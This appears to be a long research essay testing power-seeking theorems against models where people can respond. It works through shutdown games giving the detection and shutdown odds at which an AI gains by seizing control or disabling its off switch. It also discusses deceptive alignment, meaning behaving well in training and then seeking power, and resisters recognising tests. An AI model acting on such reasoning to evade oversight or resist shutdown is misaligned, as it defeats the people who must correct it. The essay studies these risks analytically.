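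For now, an AI agent's promises may fail for simpler reasons. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise actions they have no means of carrying out, such as checking on something tomorrow when they can't act after the conversation ends. Some agents also keep no memory between sessions, so one that promises never to misuse an ability won't know in the next session that it made the promise. People could still judge such an agent by its record across many sessions, as long as they keep that record themselves and the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime.

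## Judging whether a capability gap makes people part of the background

If an AI were far more capable than everyone around it, nobody could stop it whatever it did, so it might not need to commit to anything. People would then be part of the background, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, and the theorems might apply again. Harris defended his simulated human's fixed policy in roughly this way, though he conceded that this argument fits only the limit case.

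"Part of the background" could mean that people can't change the outcome, that they don't notice what the AI has become able to do, that the AI can predict them, or that they adapt too slowly, and there may be other meanings. A capability gap could cause any one of these without the others, and they affect the shutdown example differently. In that example, the AI and people each get 3 if the AI works and 0 if people shut it down. If the AI seizes control, it gets 5 and people get −5. In the original version, people always notice the ability to seize control and shutdown always works, so gaining that ability lowers the AI's payoff from 3 to 0.

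### People who can't change the outcome

Suppose that an attempt to shut down an AI that has the ability works only with probability q, and that the AI seizes control if the attempt fails. People still try, because they get −5(1 − q) on average if they try and −5 if they leave the AI running. The AI then gets 5(1 − q) on average, so it does better by gaining the ability if q is below 0.4, as in the earlier case where people noticed the ability with probability q.

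An off switch that works half the time is enough to deter this AI from gaining the ability, because its expected payoff from doing so would be only 2.5. If people could stop it only three times in ten, it would do better by gaining the ability. The AI can therefore ignore people who still have some power to stop it.

The threshold depends on what each outcome is worth to the AI. If working is worth w, control is worth s and shutdown is worth 0, the AI does better by gaining the ability when q is below 1 − w/s. If control were worth 30 instead of 5, people would have to stop the AI at least nine times in ten to deter it. If control stayed at 5 but working were worth 4.5 instead of 3, stopping it one time in ten would be enough. A growing capability gap can therefore weaken deterrence both by making shutdown less reliable and by making control worth more to an AI that could do more with it.

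This threshold applies to an AI with known payoffs, but the power-seeking theorems are about unknown goals, and for them even a small q matters. In the earlier version with permanent states, an AI without the ability can reach Work or Off. If people leave it running, an AI with the ability can reach Work, Off or Control. Suppose the rewards for these three states are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that people try to shut down every AI with the ability, whatever its goal.

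| Chance that shutdown works | Arrangements that favour gaining the ability | Arrangements that favour staying without it | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, the ability helps an AI that wants Control most and makes no difference to the others. In the second row, an AI that wants Work most now does better without the ability, because it has no use for it and having it brings a 10% risk of shutdown. So the count can differ between a gap that makes people almost powerless and one that makes them completely powerless. Turner and colleagues' comparison of states doesn't apply to the second or third row, because neither position contains a relabelled copy of what the other offers.

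### People who don't notice

Now suppose that people also miss the ability with probability u, and that when they miss it they suspect nothing and leave the AI running. The AI then gets

5u + 5(1 − u)(1 − q) = 5(1 − (1 − u)q)

This is more than 3 if (1 − u)q is below 0.4. Because the two safeguards' probabilities multiply, both can be too weak in combination even if either would be enough when the other is perfect. For example, if people notice the ability 60% of the time and shutdown works 60% of the time, they stop the AI only 36% of the time, and the AI does better by gaining the ability.

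The value of gaining the ability depends heavily on whether people suspect the AI. Suppose people notice the ability 30% of the time, and their attempts to shut the AI down succeed 80% of the time. If they trust any AI that shows no sign of the ability, gaining it is worth 5 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 3.8. But, as with an ability that people can never detect, people who know these odds will expect the AI to have it and will try to shut the AI down whether or not they see signs of it. The AI then gets 5 × 0.2 = 1.

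The AI still gains the ability. People would now also shut down an AI that lacked it, and that AI would get 0, assuming it couldn't resist. In the only equilibrium, the AI gains the ability and gets 1, and people get −1. Each side would have gotten 3 if the ability had never been available.

A power-seeking theorem would correctly predict the AI's behaviour in this case, but for the wrong reason. The AI gains the ability because people already expect it to, and having that option has made it worse off. It would give up the option if it could prove that it had done so.

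### People who are predictable

The AI in the original example predicts people perfectly, and the ability still leaves it 3 worse off. An analyst can write predictable people into the transition function, but the function must also include their response to the ability.

Prediction can help an AI exploit some other weakness. Suppose shutdown always works, but people fail to check the AI's abilities on 30% of occasions. If the AI can't tell which occasions these are, gaining the ability gives it an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from working, so it keeps working. If it can tell, it gains the ability only when nobody will check, and averages 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6. People never see anything wrong. Even if they understand the AI's strategy, they think there is a 30% chance that it has the ability, which is below the 3/8 at which they would shut it down. If they failed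 to check on 40% of occasions, that chance would be above 3/8, so they would shut the AI down and it would get nothing.

Some evidence suggests that AI can predict people well when they aren't trying to be unpredictable. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained a model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. Current models may well be more accurate than the ones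 in these studies.

Answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to switch off an AI that may be watching for the decision. People who know an AI is modelling them can also change their procedure. If they roll dice to decide when to check, an AI with a perfect model of their psychology can predict only how often they check. In the example above, rolling dice would bring the AI's payoff from gaining the ability back down to 1.5.

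### People who adapt too slowly

Suppose the AI gets a reward of 3 at every step while it works and 5 at every step while it is in control. If it seizes control, people take k steps to respond and then shut it down for good. With a discount factor of γ, seizing control is better if 5(1 − γ^k) > 3, or γ^k < 0.4. This requires people to take at least nine steps to respond when γ is 0.9, and at least 92 when γ is 0.99.

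The patient agents in the theorems' strongest results gain the least from slow responses. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, no finite delay is long enough to make temporarily seizing control worthwhile.

A delay is much more valuable to an AI that can use it to make its control permanent. If the AI needs five steps to disable the off switch and people need six to respond, it never has to give control back, and people lose the ability they had at the start to change the outcome. Because the result depends almost entirely on who finishes first, a small gap in speed could have the same effect as a huge one.

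### Why a large gap might be enough

The best reason to expect the theorems' prediction to hold again when the capability gap is large comes from Tarsney, who defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do better than this, whatever its goals. By contrast, we often need to know an agent's goals to say which of two lesser positions it would choose.

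Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome would choose the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome would choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still show which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. But both agents would prefer absolute power to either position.

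No real agent has absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can bring about make only small changes in how attractive its position is. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good (w close to s in the shutdown example) and for cases where seeking power has large downsides (a high q).

Counting goals supports the same conclusion. In the table above, a 10% chance of shutdown was enough to split the goals evenly because the ability opened up only one new outcome. If it opened up eight, the AI's favourite outcome would be one of the new ones in 80% of arrangements and Work in only 10%. With a small enough chance of shutdown, the split would be about eight to one in favour of gaining the ability. So the prediction is fairly robust if people are nearly powerless and the ability would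 give the AI nearly everything.

Tarsney's definition still takes other people's dispositions as given, as the pizza example showed. An AI could have near-absolute power because nobody can resist it or because nobody currently wants to, and in the second case it loses that power if people change their minds. A capability gap therefore makes people part of the background only if it leaves them unable to resist.

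In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage large enough for complete world domination. He argues that one project is more likely to get it if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. For an AI to have this advantage in the example, q would have to be close to 0 against everyone's combined efforts, including those of other AIs. Being much more capable than the average person, or than the company that built it, wouldn't be enough.

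Some arguments about advanced AI assume that the more capable side wins. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, such as rewards that people send when they are satisfied. The agent cannot tell from any observation whether its goal is to satisfy people or just to receive the reward, so it has an incentive to take control of how rewards are sent. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that under their assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. One of those assumptions, according to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that such an agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game "if winning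 is possible".

The condition at the end matters because some games can't be won by skill alone, such as noughts and crosses against a careful child. In the original shutdown example, the AI plays perfectly and people might be worse than it at everything except pressing a button, but the AI still can't win because the button works. Someone who relies on this assumption has to show that the AI has some route to a low q, and that argument depends on locks, power supplies and access permissions at least as much as on intelligence.

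### Weaker players and superhuman Go programs

The assumption can also fail when winning is possible. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

1. They let an adversary play many games against KataGo, whose policy stayed fixed. The adversary could also ask KataGo's neural network what it would do in any position.
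2. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't search ahead, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo.
3. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and failing to notice that the ring was about to be captured.
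4. The second adversary beat the patched program in every one of 1,048 games without search, and in 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which already made it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the unpatched program still lost 72% of the time.

The adversaries used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, and they play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts learned the second trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversaries, but the adversaries beat KataGo, so we can't predict who beats whom from a single ranking of skill.

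Here the stronger player was part of the background, because its policy was fixed and the weaker player adapted to it. The experiments also show how much a good model of an opponent can help. Against a KataGo that examined only eight positions per move, the first adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's moves exactly, and 15% when it used a rougher approximation.

KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions from such attacks. This lowered the attacks' win rates and made them harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's network from December 2023. After the developer added positions from that attack to the training data, another version won 56% against the network from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

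People trying to control an AI are in some ways better placed than a human Go player facing KataGo. An AI's developers can run copies of it as often as they like to look for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did, whereas an AI can't practise on copies of its developers. But the adversaries lost many games without consequence before they found a winning trick, and people might get only one chance to stop an AI that was seizing control. KataGo would also have been harder to exploit if it could learn during a match or distinguish practice from a real game. So the Go results are good evidence that a large gap in skill doesn't guarantee victory, but much weaker evidence that people would find an AI's flaw in time.

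### Acting before the gap opens

A large gap takes time to develop, and people can respond while they are still able to. Suppose an AI has no way to seize control this year but will be able to gain one next year, when shutdown will work only 20% of the time. It will then gain that ability, because doing so will be worth 5 × 0.8 = 4 to it. If people leave it running, they get 3 this year and an average of −4 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that comes to 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so they do better to shut it down now.

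People here are in the position of Powell's declining state, which may have reason to act before it loses power. An analyst who looks only at next year would call people part of the background, and would miss that they might stop the AI before then.

This happens only if people foresee the gap. If they wrongly believed that shutdown would still work half the time next year, they would expect the AI to keep working, since 2.5 is less than 3, and they would leave it running. A gap that opens suddenly, or looks smaller than it is, therefore favours the AI.

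Developers have started to act on forecasts of this kind and on incidents like the one behind OpenAI's autumn pause. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, lists an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has postponed training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement. It also lists a TechCrunch report that OpenAI has joined Anthropic's call for slower development, without committing to particular measures. Two weeks is very little time if the capability gap takes years to develop, but the wait might matter if an AI could improve itself within days.

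### How large the gap is and how fast it is growing

Nobody has measured q or u for current AI systems and the people who run them. The closest thing to a general measure of the gap is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is now as long as 27 hours for public models and doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

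The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals only a little over four months of progress.

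A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The gap also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's update that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This unevenness matters for the four meanings of "background". Breaking into the computer that controls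 an off switch has a clear test of success, and models are improving fastest at tasks of that kind. Keeping suspicious people from noticing something over several months is much more open-ended. The chance that shutdown works might therefore fall well before people stop noticing what an AI can do.

Work inside AI companies may be messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Naam also finds that the difference is growing, so AI performance on real work may fall further behind the trend.

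#### Forecasts of the gap

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the gap to widen very soon. They think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their main evidence is another METR report, which estimated that Anthropic has been progressing about twice as fast as it used to (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. An AI that speeds up its own development gives people less time to adapt with each improvement.

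Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody will deliberately slow AI development by much. This holds people's policy fixed, just as folding people into the environment does. In the same post, they try to change that policy by calling for an industry-wide pause because of what they forecast. Anyone who uses the forecast to argue that people will soon be part of the background should also state the assumption.

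In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but doubt that this will transform society at the same pace. They see a large and growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

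Slow organisations could make people more or less safe. If hospitals, banks and power companies are slow to connect AI to their systems, an AI seeking control would have less within reach, and q would stay higher. But the same organisations may also be slow to improve their defences, and slow adaptation is one way people become part of the background. Kapoor and colleagues recommend work on society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. The shutdown example supports this, because raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 would change what the AI does even if its goals and abilities stayed the same.

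### Other AIs of similar strength

Comparing an AI with unaided people can also exaggerate the gap, because people have AI too. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) objects to treating AI as something like a separate species and compares it to electricity and the internet. If AI remains a tool that many people use, their ability to notice and stop a dangerous system should rise along with that system's ability to resist.

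Suppose people could stop an AI with probability 0.2, and a second AI that guards the off switch could stop it with probability 0.3. Neither would deter it alone. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so at least one stops the AI with probability 0.44, and the AI no longer benefits from gaining the ability. An AI can thus be far more capable than people and still face a response it has to take into account.

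Several AIs of similar strength will probably exist if developers can't keep their methods secret. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. That would prevent any one AI from getting far ahead of the rest. If the model were stolen, both sides would also have the same one, and similar systems may share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' ring attack beat other superhuman Go programs that their adversary had never played. If whatever defeats the people in the example always defeats the guard too, or the other way round, adding the weaker one leaves the combined chance of stopping the AI at 0.3.

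The second AI must also want to stop the first. If it expects to gain more from sharing control than from guarding the switch, it may help the first AI instead, which lowers q. An analyst therefore has to consider what the other AIs want and expect from each other, even if people no longer influence the outcome.

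## Checking the theorems' other assumptions

If an AI were the only agent in the world, its environment would be fixed, and the theorems couldn't go wrong by leaving out other agents. So we can check whether an objection to the theorems depends on the fixed-environment assumption by asking whether it would still apply to an AI that was alone. Several of the best-known objections would still apply.

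### Staying on and disempowering people

Thorstad separates three claims that people who worry about power-seeking AI often conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The third and strongest is that they would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

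A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish the strongest claim. Thorstad thinks resistance to shutdown matters mainly later in the argument, as a reply to people who expect to switch off an AI that is already trying to take over. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad finds a similar gap in the informal arguments, which need strong further premises to get from the claim that a goal is instrumentally useful to the claim that an AI would resist shutdown catastrophically.

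The word "power" makes it easy to confuse keeping options open with seeking power over others. Clark describes power-seeking as already proven for optimal policies and for learned goals under certain assumptions, which is fair because Clark means only a tendency to keep options open. An AI could have that tendency because it wanted to save the whales. Even an AI that wanted power over others might not want very much of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

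Defenders of the theorems can reply that people with an off switch are an obstacle to most goals, so an AI might disempower them just to stay on, but that depends on how else it could stay on. In the shutdown example, an AI that can't seize control stays on by doing useful work, and nobody loses any power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that getting rid of people would keep an AI's options open. Other agents tend to force an AI to make more decisions, so a future without them might offer it fewer choices.

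Suppose a very patient AI could end up with any of nine lasting outcomes. Four need people's cooperation, three are possible only once people are gone, and two are possible either way. The AI could have any of nine goals, each of which puts one unit of reward on a different one of these outcomes. The AI can remove people now or leave them alone, and if it leaves them alone it can still try to remove them later.

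| What people do | Goals that favour removing them now | Goals that favour leaving them alone | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Shut the AI down 20% of the time if it leaves them alone | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Also defeat 20% of attempts to remove them, and shut the AI down | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, removing people permanently closes off four outcomes, while waiting closes off none. So if people were a passive part of the environment, the options argument would count against removing them. In the second row, an AI that has no use for people does better by removing them before they can shut it down. In the third row, an AI that could get what it wants either way no longer gains by attacking, because an attack is as risky as leaving people alone.

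Whether an AI has reason to remove people therefore depends on how they would respond, and researchers could settle the question for given payoffs by using a model that includes those responses. This objection is entirely about other agents, because an AI that was alone would have nobody to disempower.

### Random desires and survival

Gallow also asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives every possible outcome a random value. The values are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall above that average as below it. He counts outcomes as different if Sia reached them through different choices, so Sia can care about what it does as well as what it gets. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to attack humanity.

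For a single choice between two actions, with no further choices to come, this gives no prediction, because Sia is equally likely to prefer either action whatever the actions do. With three or more actions, and values that follow a normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. Suppose two actions each have one certain outcome, and a third leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The third action's value is the average of four random values, which is rarely very high, so it is the best action 28% of the time, compared with 36% for each of the others.

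This bias doesn't obviously favour gathering resources or improving technology, since the results of both can be hard to predict. It might not favour attacking people either. Gallow notes that the result of an attack could depend heavily on how humanity responded, which would leave a lot to chance.

Future choices create a stronger bias. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and has to take exactly one. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so there is a 90% chance that it waits. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' theorems.

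But an agent that favours having more choices doesn't necessarily favour staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the plans available to Sia start with a round of roulette, so if it chooses a whole plan in advance and its values are normally distributed, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow finds a weaker bias in the same direction if Sia decides again at each step.

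This result relies on counting goals that distinguish surviving one round from surviving two. Few designers would give an AI such a goal, and an AI that cared only about being alive at the end would take the safe option. So the example is better evidence against counting all goals equally than against the idea that realistic agents would protect themselves. The example works without any other agents, and adding them wouldn't turn the bias towards choices into a bias towards survival.

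Gallow does find some support for the traditional claim that agents tend to preserve their desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and can first change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose the first. If it keeps its current desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. Even if Sia also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them is the better choice two-thirds of the time, assuming the values of the possible results are drawn independently from the same distribution.

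Other agents could give an AI a reason to change its goals rather than preserve them, because it might gain by visibly adopting a goal that they trust, as Bostrom suggested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Positions that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney's proof that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions uses the last section's example with n outcomes instead of four. In one decision tree, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/(n − 1). In another tree, it gets an outcome of its choice with probability 3/(n + 2) and each of the others with probability 1/(n + 2). The table gives the expected utility of each tree for two kinds of agent.

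| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise the probability of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for all the others | 1 | (n + 1)/(n + 2) |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for all the others | 1/(n − 1) | 3/(n + 2) |

The agent in the first row is easy to please and prefers the first tree, which rules out an outcome. The agent in the second row is hard to please and prefers the second tree. If we rank the first tree at least as high as the second, we will predict badly when nearly all the agents we might meet are hard to please, because nearly all of them will choose the second tree. If we rank the second tree higher, we will predict badly when nearly all of them are easy to please. Neither ranking is reliable unless we know more about where the agent's goals come from.

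Rearranging the rewards doesn't change the agent's preference here. With four outcomes, an agent prefers ruling one out to raising a probability exactly when its two middle outcomes are worth more in total than its best and worst together. If the rewards are 10, 9, 8 and 0, the agent prefers to rule one out under all 24 arrangements. If they are 10, 2, 1 and 0, it prefers to raise a probability under all 24. These two sets of arrangements, called orbits, give opposite results, so no single answer covers "most goals" here.

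POWER assigns a number to each position, but only by assuming a distribution of rewards. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the two positions have the same average value, 0.6, and an agent is equally likely to choose either. With more than four outcomes, the average value is higher for the position that raises a probability.

The best reply is Tarsney's own point that near-absolute power would attract most agents anyway. Other agents don't cause this difficulty, since an AI alone could face the same choice between the two trees, but they probably make it more common. For example, an AI might have to choose between partners who would let it veto any one plan and partners who would help it with any one plan, and neither group clearly offers more power.

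### Dreamland and what counts as a state

Thorstad also uses the counting argument to conclude that most goals can favour confinement in a harmless place, which the argument's defenders probably won't like. Suppose designers replace an AI's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the AI does things like count sheep. The AI can move freely among these states but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. For example, if a patient robot cares only about where it settles, and can choose among the Lab, the Yard and eight states in Dreamland, its favourite is in Dreamland in 80% of the possible arrangements of its preferences.

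The theorems' conclusion about shutdown relies on counting states. Anyone who trusts that count should conclude that designers can make AI much safer by building a Dreamland. One could object that a sophisticated AI would see all the sheep-counting there as much the same, but this objection gives up counting states, and so undermines the theorems' conclusion too.

Even an indicator light can have this effect. Suppose a light comes on when the robot shuts down, and the robot can choose one of four colours for it. If we count each colour as a separate state, the robot has four ways to be off and only two places to be on, so the arrangements split 2 to 1 in favour of switching off. If we ignore the light, there is only one way to be off, and they split 2 to 1 in favour of staying on.

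Turner has argued that analysts can't choose a model's states freely, because how the world works and what the AI can observe and do determine them. Pac-Man's death could count as a vast number of different endings only if the AI's input distinguished them. Critics answered that someone still has to choose the AI's inputs, and that different reasonable designs might give different answers. A very coarse version of Pac-Man might have only three states: start, death and survival. Avoiding the ghost would then keep no more options open than dying.

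One critic proposed adding a log that records everything an AI does and has no other effect. Under the critic's assumptions, this makes POWER the same in every state, as perfect memory did in the robot's case, so the theorems' prediction disappears. Turner replied that the log changes which goals we are counting, because most of them now depend on what it contains. If we count only goals that don't depend on the log, the original prediction returns.

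This is a reasonable reply, and it works for the pilot light too. But it means the structure of the environment can't support the prediction by itself. We also need some reason to think that real goals won't depend on logs and lights. Turner expects the goals people give AIs to be much more structured than a random choice among all possible goals. This is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it.

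Another possible answer to Dreamland is that an AI that stayed outside might be able to run the same simulation on its own computers. It would then have everything Dreamland offers and more, so the count would favour staying out.

An AI could face a Dreamland or a log even if there were no other agents. Other agents make it harder to choose the states, which may have to include what each agent remembers and believes. They also affect how much Dreamland is worth. Suppose people have a 5% chance of closing it at each step, after which the robot gets nothing. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 per step in Dreamland is then worth about 17, instead of the 100 it would be worth if Dreamland lasted forever. A reward of only 0.2 per step outside is worth more, at 20. An AI that wanted to spend its time in Dreamland might therefore try to make sure, before entering, that nobody could close it.

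### The goals that training produces

Even if we count goals correctly, we may learn little about a particular AI. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, he would prefer a crime under most rearrangements of his values, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI may accept shutdown because it was trained to, so its goal isn't necessarily a matter of luck, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it resist.

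Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by counting only goals that fit an AI's behaviour in training. But training may still make some of these goals far more likely than others. Turner endorses a comparison with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly all the functions that fit the examples get most of the other sums wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but in practice such networks learn to add. The comparison shows that what is true of most goals that fit the training data can be a very bad guide to what training produces, though it doesn't show that trained AIs will have good goals.

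A better argument for expecting power-seeking would explain why training favours it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests one way this could happen:

1. An AI develops a broad goal that its designers didn't intend.
2. It predicts that supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well during training.
3. Its good behaviour earns a high reward, which reinforces the goal behind it.
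4. When the AI notices that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

This argument assumes that the AI has already developed such a goal and can tell when its supervisors are able to penalise it. It doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely.

The model should also include supervisors, who test trained AIs and discard those that resist shutdown. Suppose that 90 of every 100 trained AIs would resist. If the test catches 90% of the resisters, 9 of them remain along with the 10 other AIs, so slightly under half of the deployed AIs would resist. If every resister recognises the test and behaves well, the test catches none and the share stays at 90%. Modelling responsive agents therefore makes Thorstad's objection more precise. The share of possible goals that favour resisting shutdown matters less than which goals survive training and testing, and which ones survive depends on how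 well people and AIs anticipate each other.

Turner now thinks it was a mistake to treat the reward function as a trained AI's goal. In his view, reward mainly controls how training changes an AI's network. If designers reward a robot for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever made it pick up litter, such as a habit of looking for litter and moving towards it. The robot needn't want the reward or have found the policy that would earn the most. The theorems of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, are about policies that are optimal for a reward function. Turner says that thinking of AIs as reward maximisers led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems, and he has called his two main papers on them irrelevant counting arguments.

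Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on tasks that gradually encouraged it to tamper with its own reward. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't trying to maximise reward for its own sake, but weak evidence about what other goals it might have had. Turner has also become less sure that AIs won't pursue reward, because language models already know what reward is when this kind of training starts. Training could then strengthen any tendency they have to seek it.

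Defenders of the theorems can interpret the reward function as what an AI wants rather than as its training signal. Turner still thinks the theorems are relevant to AIs that choose actions for their expected outcomes, and he considers his later work with Tadepalli more realistic because it doesn't require optimal policies. But this defence works only for AIs with fairly stable goals, and we would still have to find out what those goals are. Adding other agents to the model doesn't help with either problem.

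The table sorts the main objections by what would happen to them in a model where other agents can respond. "Answer" means that the model could settle the question in a particular case, in favour of either side.

| Objection | Raised by | Would it apply to an AI that was alone? | Effect of adding responsive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people | Thorstad | No | Answer: the model can show whether staying on requires taking power from people |
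| Removing people may close off options | Gallow | No | Answer: the model can compare what the AI could achieve with and without them |
| Some positions can't be ranked by power | Tarsney | Yes | Sharpen: other agents probably make such choices more common |
| The prediction depends on what counts as a state | Turner's critics | Yes | Sharpen: the state may have to record what others remember and believe |
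| Most rearranged goals say little about a particular AI | Thorstad | Yes | Sharpen: people select which AIs to deploy, and AIs may behave well to be selected |
| Dreamland would attract most agents | Thorstad | Yes | Leave untouched: people can make Dreamland less attractive, but counting states is still a poor guide |
| Favouring more choices isn't the same as favouring survival | Gallow | Yes | Leave untouched: the roulette example needs only one agent |
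| Trained AIs may not pursue reward | Turner | Yes | Leave untouched: we still have to find out what training produces |
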